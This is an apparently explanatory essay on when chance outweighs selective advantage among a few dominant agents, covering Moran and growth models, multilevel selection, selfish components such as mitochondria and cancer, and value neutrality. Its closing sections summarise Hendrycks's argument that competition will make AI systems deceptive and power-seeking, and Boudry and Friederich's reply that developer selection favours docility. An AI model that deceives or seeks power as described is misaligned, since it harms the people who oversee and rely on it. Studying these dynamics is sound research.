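Hanson calls the result "cultural drift", meaning change that selection doesn't keep in check rather than a cultural equivalent of genetic drift. Some of it may be a random walk, but some, unlike genetic drift, has a predictable direction, such as a return to the habits of foragers as the pressures that turned people into farmers relax. Critics have objected that genetic drift is weak in large populations, so it can't explain the problems of societies of many millions. Hanson replies that he is using "drift" in its everyday sense.

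If a few hundred cultures regularly replaced one another, chance would decide the fate of any cultural difference with an advantage much smaller than about half a percent per replacement. With hundreds of thousands of cultures, the threshold would be about a thousand times lower. But Hanson complains that replacement has almost stopped, and in that case neither drift nor selection among cultures has much effect. His argument therefore depends mainly on slow turnover and rapid change within cultures, and the drift barrier adds little to it.

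Some critics argue that selection is still acting, through cultural competition. Habits that lead to small families may spread because people copy those with high status, much as a peacock's tail spreads because peahens prefer it. Hanson answers that the markers of status changed without selection to keep them useful. The disagreement is partly about what should count as success, since a habit can spread easily between people and still make the group that adopts it less likely to survive.

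Selection between groups may also have slowed without becoming weak. Hanson notes that religious groups such as the Amish double in number about every 20 years. At that rate, a group of one million would reach eight billion in about 260 years, and a growth advantage that large is far above any drift threshold. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* objects that if such groups replace today's liberal culture, selection is working as it should, and the loss is bad only by that culture's standards. Hanson replied there that people who value their culture have reason to prevent its replacement, as Romans who liked theirs had reason to resist the rise of Christianity.

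Another contributor to that discussion expected some of the Amish to adopt liberal values and split off as the group grew. That would break Yudkowsky's condition of accurate inheritance. If descendants abandon the customs that made their ancestors numerous, the group's growth doesn't spread those customs.

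## How does chance compare with advantage when there are only a few dominant agents?

With only a few dominant agents, chance can overwhelm a large advantage or hardly matter, depending on how often agents replace one another, how large the shocks to their resources are and how long the competition lasts. A dominant agent is one of a handful of actors, such as states, firms, AI systems or coalitions, that together control most resources. Treating five of them as a population with N = 5 suggests that chance will outweigh any advantage well below 1/N, or 20%. That is right if agents fail and are replaced by copies of one another, much as organisms die and reproduce, but it can be badly wrong if they only grow at different rates. The cases below use standard models for illustration, and their numbers are not estimates for real states or firms.

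### When agents fail and copies of others take their place

The Australian statistician Patrick Moran proposed his model in 1958. It suits a small group better than the Wright-Fisher model because members change one at a time instead of a whole generation at once. Each step has three parts:

1. One of the N agents makes a copy of itself. An agent of the favoured type is r times as likely to do so as any other agent.
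2. One of the remaining agents fails, each with the same probability.
3. The copy takes the failed agent's place.

The favoured type has relative fitness r, so r = 1.01 means a 1% advantage. Suppose i of the N agents are of this type. Their number rises if one of them makes the copy and one of the N − i others fails, and it falls if the reverse happens. Both events involve the same i × (N − i) pairs of agents, so a rise is exactly r times as likely as a fall, whatever i is.

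Let uᵢ be the chance that the favoured type eventually holds every place. It must equal the average chance after the next step, which gives

uᵢ₊₁ − uᵢ = (uᵢ − uᵢ₋₁)/r.

Each extra agent therefore adds 1/r times as much to the chance as the one before it. The additions must take the chance from 0 to 1, so u₁ × (1 + 1/r + 1/r² + … + 1/r^(N−1)) = 1, and a single favoured agent takes over with probability

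u₁ = (1 − 1/r) / (1 − 1/r^N).

For small advantages, this is Kimura's formula with Ns in place of 2Ns, because drift is twice as fast per generation in the Moran model.

| Advantage of a single agent | 5 agents | 100 agents | 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 20.4% | 1.6% | 0.99% |
| 10% | 24% | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 50% | 38% | 33% | 33% |
| 100% | 52% | 50% | 50% |

Among 1,000 agents, a 1% advantage makes an agent about ten times as likely to take over as it would be by luck alone. Among five, the same advantage raises the chance only from 20% to about 20.4%. One of the five would have to be about 93% more successful than its rivals to have a 50% chance of taking over.

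The order of events also matters in so small a group. Tkadlec, Pavlogiannis and colleagues (2019), in *Limits on amplifiers of natural selection under death-Birth updating*, compare the model above with one in which a random agent fails first and the others then compete for the vacancy. The chance of taking over becomes

(1 − 1/N) × (1 − 1/r) / (1 − 1/r^(N−1)).

With five agents, a 50% advantage now gives a 33% chance instead of 38%. No advantage can raise the chance above 80%, because a lone agent has a one-in-five chance of failing before it copies itself. The two formulas converge as N grows. *Most undirected random graphs are amplifiers of selection for Birth-death dynamics* (2015) also describes selection as weaker when death comes first, even if every member can replace every other.

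This weakening depends on the kind of advantage. Suppose the favoured agent is no better at filling vacancies, but each of its rivals is r times as likely to fail. Then a rise in the favoured type is again exactly r times as likely as a fall, and the first formula holds even though failure comes first. An agent with an advantage in survival therefore does better here than one with an equal advantage in expansion.

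Real turnover might mix the two orders. Tkadlec and colleagues found that the chance of taking over is then almost exactly a weighted average of the two formulas, so with an even mixture, one agent among five with a 50% advantage has about a 36% chance. Geography can lower the chance further. If failure comes first and only neighbours can fill a vacancy, a single advantaged agent with two neighbours has a one-in-three chance of failing before either of them, so its chance of taking over cannot exceed two thirds.

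Chance acts faster when agents are replaced more often. Among N equally fit agents, it takes (N − 1)² replacements on average until all of them descend from one original agent. For five agents that is 16 replacements, so if one agent failed and was replaced every ten years, chance would leave a single lineage after about 160 years on average.

### When agents survive but grow at different rates

Now suppose that two agents start with equal resources and neither ever fails. Each period, each agent's resources grow by a predictable percentage plus a random shock. Growth multiplies resources, so it is easiest to track the logarithm of the ratio of their resources. This logarithm changes by g per period on average, where g is the gap between the agents' typical growth rates, and the random part of the change has variance v.

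After t periods the advantage has moved the log ratio by t × g, while chance has typically moved it by √(t × v). The two are equal when

t = v/g².

If two agents have independent growth shocks of 10% per period, v = 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. With a growth gap of 1% per period, the effect of the advantage exceeds that of chance after 0.02/0.0001 = 200 periods. The faster grower leads with probability 53% after one period, 62% after 20, 84% after 200 and 99% after 1,000. After 1,000 periods, it typically has about 22,000 times as much as its rival.

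| Size of each agent's shocks | Gap of 0.1% | Gap of 1% | Gap of 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 200 periods | 2 periods | less than 1 period |
| 10% | 20,000 periods | 200 periods | 8 periods |
| 30% | 180,000 periods | 1,800 periods | 72 periods |

The gap must be between typical growth rates, because average growth is misleading when shocks multiply. A 10% gain followed by a 10% loss leaves 99% of the original. *Ergodicity breaking in geometric Brownian motion* (Peters and Klein, 2012) analyses the standard model of such growth, in which an agent with average growth μ and shocks of variance σ² typically grows at μ − σ²/2 over a long time. In the paper's example, μ is 5% and σ² is 0.2, so the average over a huge number of agents grows at 5% per period while almost every agent eventually shrinks at 5%. An agent with 17% shocks grows about one percentage point more slowly than an agent with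 10% shocks and the same average growth, which would cancel the 1% advantage used above.

Chance alone can produce large differences. If neither of two agents has an advantage and shocks are 10% per period, then after 1,000 periods there is an even chance that one has more than 20 times as much as the other. *The sum of log-normal variates in geometric Brownian motion* (2018) notes that inequality in this model grows indefinitely even when the agents never interact. So one agent's dominance is not evidence that it had an advantage unless enough time has passed for an advantage to outweigh chance.

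The economists Blume and Easley (2008) arrive at the same mathematics from a different model in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*. Their traders bet on uncertain events, and wealth moves towards those whose bets pay off, though no trader dies or copies another. In the simplest version, the log ratio of two traders' wealth has a steady trend plus a random walk, and the trend depends on how accurate the traders' beliefs are and how much they save.

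Suppose a coin is fair, and one trader knows this while another believes the chance of heads is 60%. If both save equally, the accurate trader's log advantage grows by about 0.020 per toss on average, with a variance of 0.041 per toss, so the expected advantage exceeds its standard deviation after about 100 tosses. If the second trader believes the chance is 51%, this takes about 10,000 tosses.

A trader who saves more can win despite having less accurate beliefs. In this example, the trader who puts the probability at 60% would win in the long run if they spent 2% of their wealth per period and the accurate trader spent 5%. If two traders are equally wrong in opposite directions, with estimates of 40% and 60%, their shares of wealth have no trend. Neither trader disappears, and each one's share repeatedly comes arbitrarily close to 100%.

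Blume and Easley's results assume that traders can bet on every possible event and that the economy's total resources stay within fixed limits. In their counterexample with a restricted market, one trader correctly expects savings to double each period and another wrongly expects them to triple. The optimist saves more, and the accurate trader has no way to bet against the mistake. Within ten periods, the accurate trader's share of their joint wealth falls from half to less than 2%. In growing economies, traders' willingness to shift spending between periods also affects who survives.

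Even where the market favours accurate investors, it may do so too slowly to matter. *Natural Selection in Financial Markets* (2008) calibrated a model of this kind and found the process "excessively slow". Slight differences in preferences could also let an investor with persistently wrong beliefs dominate.

### How much drift do two agents produce?

The random shocks to two agents' shares have an equivalent Ne. Frank (2011), in *Natural selection. I. Variable environments and uncertain returns on investment*, gives the change in a type's share, p, over one period as

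p(1 − p) × (R₁ − R₂)/R̄,

where R₁ and R₂ are the two types' growth factors and R̄ is the average for the whole population. When growth factors are close to 1, the variance of this change is about p²(1 − p)² × v. In an ideal haploid population it would be p(1 − p)/Ne. Setting these equal gives

Ne = 1/(p(1 − p) × v),

which is 4/v at equal shares. With v = 0.02, two agents drift like a population of 200. (The waiting time v/g² was also 200, but that is a coincidence of the numbers. Doubling the gap to 2% would cut the waiting time to 50 periods and leave Ne unchanged.)

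More generally, n agents with equal resources and independent shocks of size σ have an Ne of n/σ². This is the earlier formula N/V, with σ² as the variance in how much each member contributes to the next period. An agent with 10% shocks counts as 100 individuals, and one with 1% shocks counts as 10,000. A large agent's growth isn't necessarily noisy, since a state or firm may average over millions of smaller successes and failures.

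The growth model matches an ideal population only one period at a time, because the equivalent Ne rises as shares become unequal, from 200 at a share of 50% to about 560 at 10% and about 5,000 at 1%. In a Wright-Fisher population, drift eventually removes one variant, which ends the competition. With Ne = 200, Kimura's formula gives a variant with a 1% advantage and a starting frequency of one half an 88% chance of fixing. In the growth model, the slower agent's share shrinks but never reaches zero, so the faster grower's chance of leading approaches 100% over time, though this takes a long time if its advantage is small.

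### When shares are frozen

If instead the agents' shares never change, perhaps because a treaty fixes them or because each agent can defend what it has indefinitely, then every agent's relative fitness in the Price equation is exactly 1. Because fitness doesn't vary, there is no selection or drift between agents, however much they differ. The initial shares persist whether luck or merit produced them, and the only remaining change happens within each agent.

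Since v is zero, the formula 4/v gives an infinite Ne. In a biological population, selection could then act on the smallest difference in fitness. Here there are no differences in fitness, so we can infer little from a large Ne unless something also changes the shares.

The same five agents can therefore have very different effective sizes. If they replace one another as in the Moran model, Ne is about 2.5. If they only grow, Ne is 500 with independent shocks of 10% and 50,000 with shocks of 1%. The effect of chance depends on the process and the number of replacements or periods, as well as the number of agents. A world that barely changes could also be a slow version of the Moran model. If one of the five failed and was replaced every 1,000 years, chance would take about 16,000 years to leave a single lineage.

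### Shared shocks

The growth example assumed that the two agents' shocks were independent. A recession that halves both agents' resources leaves their ratio unchanged, so only the unshared part of a shock affects the ratio. If the correlation between the two agents' shocks is c, then v = 2σ²(1 − c). With 10% shocks and a correlation of 0.9, v falls to 0.002 and a 1% advantage takes 20 periods to overtake chance. If one agent's gain is always the other's loss, c is −1 and the same advantage takes 400 periods.

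Shocks that hit one type of agent and spare the other have the opposite effect. Take 1,000 equal agents, half of each type, with 10% shocks. If the shocks are independent, Ne is 100,000. If every agent of a type always has the same luck, Ne is 200, just as with two agents. Frank shows that the variance in a type's average success is roughly the variance for one member multiplied by the correlation between members, so a correlation of 0.1 within each type would reduce Ne to about 2,000. According to *Noise-induced stabilization and fixation in fluctuating environment* (2018), many field studies find that these shared shocks have much larger effects than the independent luck of individuals. A group of many agents that rely on the same technology or strategy may therefore drift like a very small one.

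When an agent holds most of the resources, its shocks also move the total, so its gains raise its share by less. If two equally good agents have 10% shocks and one holds 90% of the resources, that agent's expected share falls by about 0.07 percentage points per period. Frank calls this an advantage for rare types, but adds that the fluctuations are too strong for it to preserve both types in the long run.

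### Ruinous losses

In the growth model, an agent with a thousandth of its rival's resources can still recover, but real agents may collapse or lose their independence long before that. Suppose an agent is eliminated if its share falls to 1%. With a gap of 1% and v = 0.02, the faster grower wins 99% of the time and is eliminated the other 1%. If the threshold is 10%, it wins only 90% of the time.

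Elimination matters much more when the gap is smaller. With a gap of 0.1%, the faster grower wins 61% of the time if elimination comes at 1%, and 55% if it comes at 10%. Without elimination, its advantage would eventually have outweighed chance, after 20,000 periods. Elimination brings back something like the drift threshold, because chance can decide the competition before then.

Sudden collapse can make a growth advantage almost irrelevant. If each of two agents has a 0.5% chance of collapsing in any period, regardless of its size, the first collapse comes after about 100 periods on average and is equally likely to hit either agent. A 1% growth advantage would take about 200 periods to overtake ordinary shocks, and it wouldn't make collapse any less likely. If the agents' risks of collapse are instead 0.4% and 0.6%, the safer agent outlasts the other 60% of the time, as the Moran formula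 gives for two agents and r = 1.5.

Growth and safety can also conflict. Blume and Easley cite a 1999 model by Dutta and Radner in which firms that maximise the expected value of their dividends almost surely fail in finite time, while firms following other rules can survive indefinitely. Eventually, nearly all surviving firms would be ones that had not maximised profits.

Losses add noise even when they don't ruin an agent. If each agent also has a 1% chance per period of losing 90% of its resources, v rises from 0.02 to about 0.125, and a 1% advantage takes about 1,250 periods to outweigh chance instead of 200.

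A reckless type benefits from having many agents only for a while. Some economists argued in 1991 that traders who take too much risk could survive as a group, because a lucky few would gain enough to make up for the rest. Blume and Easley show, in a simplified model, that this works only with infinitely many traders. In any finite group, each reckless trader's share of wealth eventually vanishes, and so does the group's. Peters and Klein estimate that the length of time a group's growth matches the average rises only with the logarithm of the group's size. In their simulations, the gap between typical and average resources first equaled the starting resources after about 9 periods for a single agent and about 36 for a group of 1,024.

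### Advantages that change over time

A 1% advantage is unlikely to stay at 1% for hundreds of periods. Suppose the gap switches at random between 3% and −1%, still averaging 1%. If it changes every period, the waiting time rises only from 200 periods to 204. If each spell lasts 50 periods, the waiting time doubles to 400, because a long bad spell sets the better agent back far more than a few bad periods that good ones soon offset. With spells of 500 periods, it is about 2,200. *Fixation and absorption in a fluctuating environment* (Danino, 2017) uses the same three quantities for biological populations: the average advantage, the size of its fluctuations and how long they persist. If the advantage averages zero, neither agent has a long-run edge, although either may look clearly superior for a long time.

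The advantage may also depend on who is ahead. Suppose rivals learn from the leader or combine against it, so that the better agent's advantage is 1% at equal shares and shrinks steadily to zero as its share rises to 75%. With v = 0.02, no agent takes over. The better agent's share averages 75% in the long run, but it holds less than half of the resources about one eighth of the time.

If size itself helps growth, early luck can become permanent. Suppose the better agent keeps its basic 1% advantage, and whichever agent is ahead also grows faster, by up to two percentage points when it holds nearly everything. Starting from equal shares, the better agent has an 87.5% chance of becoming dominant. Otherwise its rival does, and there is almost no chance of a later reversal. If the basic advantage is only 0.1%, the better agent's chance falls to about 54%.

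## Does selection continue inside each dominant agent?

Selection can continue inside a dominant agent if its parts copy themselves and the copies inherit differences that affect how well they spread. A state contains ministries and factions, and an AI system may run as a million copies, so a world with five dominant agents could still contain millions of competing components. Selection among a million components within an agent can act on very small advantages, while selection among the five agents can act only on very large ones. Components can therefore become better at spreading within their agent and worse at serving it, unless the agent copies them exactly or polices them.

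### Selection at two levels

If each agent counts as one member of the population, the covariance term of the Price equation measures selection among agents, and the transmission term includes any effect of selection within them.

Suppose two agents are the same size, and 90% of the components in agent A and 10% in agent B are cooperative, meaning that they help the agent but harm themselves by doing so. If A grows by 10% and B doesn't grow, the cooperative share of all components rises from 50% to 51.9%. But if cooperative components leave 5% fewer copies per generation than selfish ones in the same agent, and components go through ten generations while A grows by 10%, the cooperative share falls to 84% in A, 6% in B and 47% overall.

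If A needed 100 component generations to grow that much, the cooperative share would by then be 5% in A and under 0.1% in B. The agents would be almost alike, so A's growth would raise the overall share by only about 0.1 percentage points.

Frank (2024), in *Natural selection at multiple scales*, combines the speed of competition and the difference between groups in one formula. If a component has competitiveness x and the average in its group is y, its success against its neighbours is x/y. The group's success is proportional to 1 − y, because effort spent on internal competition doesn't help the group. If groups compete h times as often as components do, fitness is (x/y) × (1 − y)^h.

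Let FST be the share of all variation in the trait that lies between groups. A small increase in x then goes with an increase in y that is FST times as large. The trait stops changing at the level z where the gain and the loss balance, (1 − FST)/z = h × FST/(1 − z), so

z = (1 − FST) / (1 − FST + h × FST).

With FST = 0.5 and h = 1, components put half of their effort into competing with each other. If groups compete only a tenth as often, that share rises to 91%.

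### When costly cooperation spreads

If a share p of the components in a group have a trait that each component either has or lacks, the trait's variance in that group is p(1 − p). FST is the total variance across the whole population minus the average variance within groups, divided by the total variance. It is 0 when all groups have the same mixture and 1 when each group is uniform and the groups differ. For agents A and B at the start, the total variance is 0.25 and the variance within each is 0.09, so FST is 0.64.

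Suppose a cooperator pays a cost c and provides a benefit b that the other members of its group share. In A and B together, a cooperator's neighbour is also a cooperator 82% of the time, and a selfish component's neighbour is a cooperator 18% of the time. The difference, 0.64, is FST. Cooperators therefore gain FST × b more than selfish components from their neighbours, and pay c, so on average cooperation spreads if

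c/b < FST.

In the example, the benefit needs to be only 1.6 times the cost. After 100 component generations of internal selection, FST falls to 0.025 and the benefit must be 40 times the cost. Crow and Aoki (1984), in *Group selection for a polygenic behavioral trait*, recommend a measure of this kind for judging how far selection among groups could favour altruism.

Migration between groups also lowers FST. In a standard model with many groups, if M haploid migrants enter each group per generation, FST settles at about 1/(1 + 2M), which is 0.33 for one migrant and 0.05 for ten. *The effects of dispersal behaviour in group selection* finds that altruism is unlikely to spread through the extinction of selfish groups alone, because this requires frequent extinction and recolonisation with little migration between the surviving groups.

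*Altruism can proliferate through group/kin selection despite high random gene flow* (2012) shows that altruism can spread at modest levels of relatedness when its benefits aren't additive, so small, isolated groups aren't always necessary. Bell, Richerson and McElreath (2009), in *Culture rather than genes provides greater scope*, compared neighbouring human groups and found that selection among large groups is more plausible for cultural differences than for genetic ones. Migrants can adopt local customs but can't change their genes, so groups can stay culturally different despite migration. States and firms may therefore stay more different from one another than animal groups do.

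The FST condition describes an average change, and chance can easily outweigh it when there are few groups. Kimura (1983), in *Diffusion model of intergroup selection*, avoided the problem by assuming infinitely many. Akdeniz and van Veelen, in *The cancellation effect at the group level*, derive results for any number. In one of their cases, groups reproduce so rarely that each new variant has either spread through its own group or vanished before any group copies itself. Let n be the number of components per group and m the number of groups, and suppose a fully cooperative group reproduces 1 + g times as fast as a fully selfish one. A cooperative mutant's chance of taking over the whole population, divided by a selfish mutant's, is then

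(1 − c)^(n − 1) × (1 + g)^(m − 1).

For small c and g, cooperation has the better chance if g × (m − 1) is larger than c × (n − 1). With five groups of a million components each, g must be more than about 250,000 times c. Discover's *Cooperation and multilevel selection* describes a related model by the mathematical biologist Martin Nowak, in which the benefit must be more than 1 + n/(m − 2) times the cost, or about 330,000 times here. In that model, no benefit is large enough if there are only two groups.

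Akdeniz and van Veelen also show that cooperation does worse when groups compete mostly with their neighbours, because a cooperative group's neighbours tend to be cooperative too and are harder to displace. The FST condition assumes that every group competes equally with every other, so it can overestimate how well cooperation does.

### The "Coalitional Darwinism" model

The 2026 essay *Fruit of Preterition* applies the drift threshold to both levels at once. It uses the name "coalitional Darwinism" for its account of how separate replicators bind themselves into a larger individual. Suppose a change in one component gives that component a fitness gain of s and costs its host r × s. (Here r is the harm to the host per unit of gain.) Selection among components can favour the change if s is larger than about 1/N(components). Selection among hosts can oppose it only if r × s is larger than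 about 1/N(hosts). So the change can spread and persist when

1/N(components) < s < 1/(r × N(hosts)).

With five hosts, a million components in each and r = 1, gains from one in a million to 20% are in this range. The essay's term for the room for such harmful changes is "selective slack". The table shows the largest gain that selection among hosts would not remove, with a million components per host.

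| Number of hosts | r = 0.01 | r = 1 | r = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | no effective limit | 20% | 0.2% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01% | no slack | no slack |

The essay calls this a toy model and describes its derivation of a similar condition elsewhere as "very heuristic". The lower limit is also a poor guide to how fast a selfish variant spreads. If components copy themselves once a day, a variant with a 10% advantage takes over a population of a million in about nine months, by the fixation-time formula given earlier. With a 0.1% advantage it takes about 76 years, and with an advantage of one in a million, more than 5,000 years.

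The upper limit on slack depends on how the hosts compete. The 20% limit applies when copies of other hosts replace those that fail. For the five agents in the earlier growth example, with an effective size of 500, the limit is 0.2% per period. If the agents' shares never change, there is no upper limit.

Selection among hosts starts to have an effect at the essay's upper limit, but selection inside them can remain stronger well above it. Akdeniz and van Veelen's formula can be applied to five groups of a million components each. If cooperating lowers a component's fitness by one in a million, a fully cooperative group must reproduce 28% faster to compensate, which is close to the essay's 20%. If it lowers fitness by one in 100,000, the group must reproduce about 12 times as fast.

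The value of r depends on how the host is organised. *Fruit of Preterition* suggests that r might be about 1/N(components) in a parliament with equal votes, about 1 where each component has a veto, and close to zero where components are fully redundant. These values describe the harm done by one component. If the same selfish change spreads to a million members of a parliament, the total harm could be a million times larger, and selection among hosts might then act on it. The formula uses a single r and doesn't distinguish the harm before the change spreads from the harm after.

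### Selfish mitochondria in worms

Experiments support the model's main prediction, that selfish components do better when hosts are few. The shortened mitochondrial DNA that Howe and Denver studied in wild *Caenorhabditis briggsae* worms increases relative to intact DNA by about 1% per generation and gives the worm no known benefit. In *Selfish Mitochondrial DNA Proliferates and Diversifies in Small, but not Large*, Phillips, Coleman-Hulbert and colleagues (2015) bred six wild strains for up to 50 generations in populations of 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 worms, with five replicates of each.

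The shortened DNA was more likely to reach high levels in the small populations. New kinds of deletion also appeared and persisted almost exclusively there. In some populations of 1,000, the level of shortened DNA fell. Phillips and colleagues cite an earlier yeast experiment in which defective mitochondrial DNA likewise remained common only where there were few cells.

By the threshold argument, selection among 1,000 worms can act on shortened DNA that reduces a worm's fitness by about 0.1%, while selection among ten requires a reduction of about 10%. These figures can't be checked against the experiment, because the effect on the worm's fitness is uncertain, and one strain with high levels of the shortened DNA has normal fertility. A 1% advantage also changes the ratio of shortened to intact molecules by only about 64% in 50 generations, so new deletions and drift within the worms probably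 contributed to the largest increases. The researchers also handled the large populations differently, using bleach to collect their eggs.

The strains also differed in how much shortened DNA they accumulated, partly because of the protective mutations described earlier. A host can therefore defend itself by preventing selfish variants from arising.

### Cancer and the body's defences

Cancer is the most familiar case of selection inside a body. A mutation that makes a cell divide when it shouldn't gives that cell's descendants an advantage over their neighbours, and the resulting tumour can kill the body. A human body has tens of trillions of cells, so on numbers alone, selection among them should have plenty of opportunity.

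Two features of animal life limit it. Each body starts from a single fertilised egg, so its cells begin almost genetically identical, and nearly all variation lies between bodies. And a tumour normally dies with its host, so its descendants can't go on adapting over many host generations. (A few contagious cancers, in dogs and Tasmanian devils for example, have escaped this limit.)

Large animals also have stronger defences against cancer. *The Evolutionary Interplay of Somatic and Germline Mutation Rates* (Beichman, Zhu and Harris, 2024) describes a puzzle the epidemiologist Richard Peto raised in the 1970s, that humans and mice have similar cancer rates although humans have orders of magnitude more cells and live much longer. Elephants have extra copies of *TP53*, a tumour-suppressing gene. Other proposed explanations include tissue structure, the immune system, the programmed death of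 damaged cells and better DNA repair. The evidence on repair is mixed. Baleen whales can live up to 200 years, but their inherited mutation rate is about the same as that of humans, so any better repair in their bodies hasn't lowered the rate in their eggs and sperm.

Defences against cancer can decay in species for which long life has no value. The turquoise killifish lives in ponds that dry up every year and develops cancers and other diseases of ageing within months. Beichman and colleagues report signs of weakened selection in nearly 40% of its genes, including several for DNA repair.

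Selection among elephants could plausibly produce these defences because elephants are numerous compared with dominant agents. In a species with an Ne of 10,000, a variant that raises survival to reproduction by 1% has an advantage 100 times the drift threshold. Among five agents that replace one another, the same advantage would be a small fraction of their drift threshold. So a dominant agent can't rely on competition with its rivals to produce or maintain its internal defences. Someone has to design them and keep them working. Yudkowsky made a similar argument about firms, whose complicated features he attributed to designers rather than selection.

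### Exact copies and policing

If every component is an exact copy, internal selection has no variation to act on. An agent could come close to this with error-checked copying, or by regularly replacing its components from a master version, which would limit variation among them as the single-celled egg does. In Frank's model, FST is then 1 and the favoured level of internal competition is zero.

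But copying may have to be very accurate. Suppose components copy themselves daily and agents replace one another about once in ten years, so that h is 1/3,650. For components to put even half of their effort into cooperation, the share of variation within agents must be below about 0.03%. Copies that learn from experience and pass on what they learn could easily vary more than that, and departments with different jobs were never copies of one another. Even identical components can compete for resources if each one aims to get more for itself. Exact copying prevents selection from making that conflict worse but doesn't remove it.

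Policing can work even when components differ. *Fruit of Preterition* lists three abilities that a group needs before it can act as a single unit: keeping outside defectors out, punishing defectors that arise inside, and suppressing internal competition. A simple calculation shows how much policing is enough. If a selfish component leaves 1 + s copies for every copy that a cooperative one leaves, and the agent detects and removes a share d of selfish components each generation, the selfish type shrinks when

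d > s/(1 + s).

To stop selfish components with a 1% advantage from spreading, the agent must remove 1% of them per generation. For a 20% advantage, it must remove 17%. Small advantages therefore need little policing, provided that the agent can recognise the components that have them. But selection inside the agent also favours components that are harder to detect. The components that do the policing can also gain by neglecting it, so the agent needs some way to check them.

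The essay also argues that too much policing can harm the host, because slightly harmful variation among components provides material for later adaptation. It even treats internal conflict as a kind of exploration that evolution has committed itself to. Some useful parts of genomes probably did begin as parasites, including the machinery that cuts stretches called introns out of a gene's RNA copy. But this doesn't show that selection preserved the conflict for the sake of exploration, and the essay claims only that such effects can exist in principle. With five hosts, selection among them would in any case be too weak to maintain a modest benefit of this kind.

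## Would value differences among a few dominant agents be selectively neutral?

Many value differences among a few dominant agents would be neutral or close to it, but that would not preserve them. Agents differ in values when they ultimately aim at different things. For example, one might want to cover its territory with cities and another with forests. Selection can act on such a difference only if it changes how fast the agents grow, how likely they are to fail or how often others copy them.

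### Three reasons for neutrality

A value difference can be neutral for any of these reasons:

1. It has no effect on growth, survival or copying. If one agent spends a tenth of its income on cities and another spends a tenth on forests, neither gains on the other.
2. It has an effect, but chance is stronger. Only this case is the drift limit.
3. The agents' shares never change, so nothing about the agents can affect them.

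The same difference in values can be selectively neutral in one process and not in another. Suppose five agents each earn 5% per period on their resources. Four reinvest everything, while the fifth spends a fifth of its earnings on forests and so grows by only 4%. If the agents only grow, with random shocks of 10% per period, the effect of the fifth agent's slower growth relative to any one rival outweighs chance after about 200 periods.

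If the agents instead fail and copies of others replace them, the handicap matters much less. Among five agents, one that is 1% less likely than its rivals to fill a vacancy has a 19.6% chance of eventually replacing them all, compared with 20% for an equal. Among 1,000 agents, the same handicap would cut that chance from one in 1,000 to about one in 2.3 million. If a treaty fixes every agent's share, the fifth agent can spend any amount on forests without falling behind.

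| Reason for neutrality | With 1,000 agents instead of five | With more frequent replacement |
|---|---|---|
| The values don't affect growth, survival or copying | Chance takes longer to eliminate values | Chance eliminates values sooner |
| Chance outweighs the effect | Selection can decide the outcome | Chance decides sooner |
| Shares never change | No difference | Selection and chance both begin to act |

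### Do values have to slow an agent down?

In 2012 the researcher Carl Shulman argued that a civilisation's altruistic aims need not slow its expansion by much. A civilisation that wants to fill space with happy lives can first expand as fast as one that only wants to expand, then use what it has gained to create those lives. The two civilisations behave alike while they compete, so the difference between their values would be selectively neutral regardless of the number of competitors.

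Postponing its aims works best for an agent if the competition eventually ends. Otherwise the agent must either postpone them forever or spend something on them now. Spending a little may still be safe. An agent that spends a ten-thousandth of its resources each period grows 0.01 percentage points more slowly, and with 10% shocks this disadvantage takes about two million periods to outweigh chance. If the agent spends 1%, the disadvantage outweighs chance after about 200 periods.

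The delay from making successors that share the same values may be harder to avoid. An agent that cares what its successors want has to check them before it hands over control, while an agent that is content with any powerful successor can skip the check. Suppose each new design doubles an agent's resources and takes ten periods to develop, and checking adds one period before work on the next can start. The careless agent's resources then double every 10 periods and the careful agent's every 11. With 10% shocks, the careless agent's advantage outweighs chance after about 500 periods, or 50 designs. If each design adds only 5% to an agent's resources, this takes about 100,000 periods.

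The careful agent's disadvantage nearly disappears if it can check one design while it develops the next. It then stays one period behind instead of falling further back.

In this example, selection acts on how much an agent cares about its successors' values. Whether the agent prefers cities or forests still makes no difference, except that checking a preference takes longer if it is hard to pass on.

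### Would competition favour selfish AIs?

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that natural selection will make advanced AI systems selfish. *The Selfish Machine*, by Boudry and Friederich, summarises his argument before disputing it. Hendrycks starts from Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, some variants survive and reproduce better than others, and offspring resemble their parents in this respect. He argues that AI systems will meet all three. In nature, selection usually produces selfish organisms, and altruism evolves only in special circumstances, such as when it helps relatives. Hendrycks also expects companies and governments to adopt whichever AI agents are most effective against their rivals, and he thinks these agents will tend to be deceptive and power-seeking.

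Selection can be too weak to prevail over chance even when Lewontin's three conditions are met. For example, five agents meet the conditions if one has a heritable 1% advantage, but that agent's chance of taking over is only slightly above one in five. Hendrycks's argument is therefore strongest for a market with thousands of competing AI systems. Once a few agents control most resources, the argument can still apply to the many copies inside each agent, but it applies much more weakly to the agents themselves.

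Boudry and Friederich object mainly to the direction Hendrycks expects selection to take. They use the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's framework, in which evolution can be more or less Darwinian along several dimensions, including how accurately individuals copy themselves and how much success depends on their own features rather than luck. One of their marginal cases of Darwinian evolution is growth without clear reproduction, as in empires and human societies. Many dominant agents would fit that description.

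Boudry and Friederich consider foresight the most important dimension. Dog breeders choose which dogs reproduce, and they have often favoured meek and obedient ones. People usually kill dogs that attack humans, or at least stop them from breeding. AI developers likewise decide which systems to release, copy or abandon, and they have reasons to reject systems that seek power. Such selection also meets Lewontin's conditions, but it favours docility.

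Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that domestication doesn't guarantee safety, since breeders have also produced fighting dogs and armies may want lethal AI. But they point out that competition can reward safety if customers and regulators demand it. Airlines, for example, compete partly on their safety records, and flying has become much safer. They accept that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft because it has so many uses and its developers understand it less well, but they see no reason why either difference would favour selfishness.

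Values under domestication are far from neutral. If a developer discards every candidate that behaves aggressively, openly aggressive systems have a selection coefficient close to −1, which is strong enough to outweigh drift even in a population of five. But domestication requires someone outside the population to do the selecting. Regulators and customers can do this for an ordinary firm, but there may be no one who can do it for a handful of agents that control most resources. Domestication can therefore explain which values a dominant agent's own AI systems would have, but not which dominant agent would prevail.

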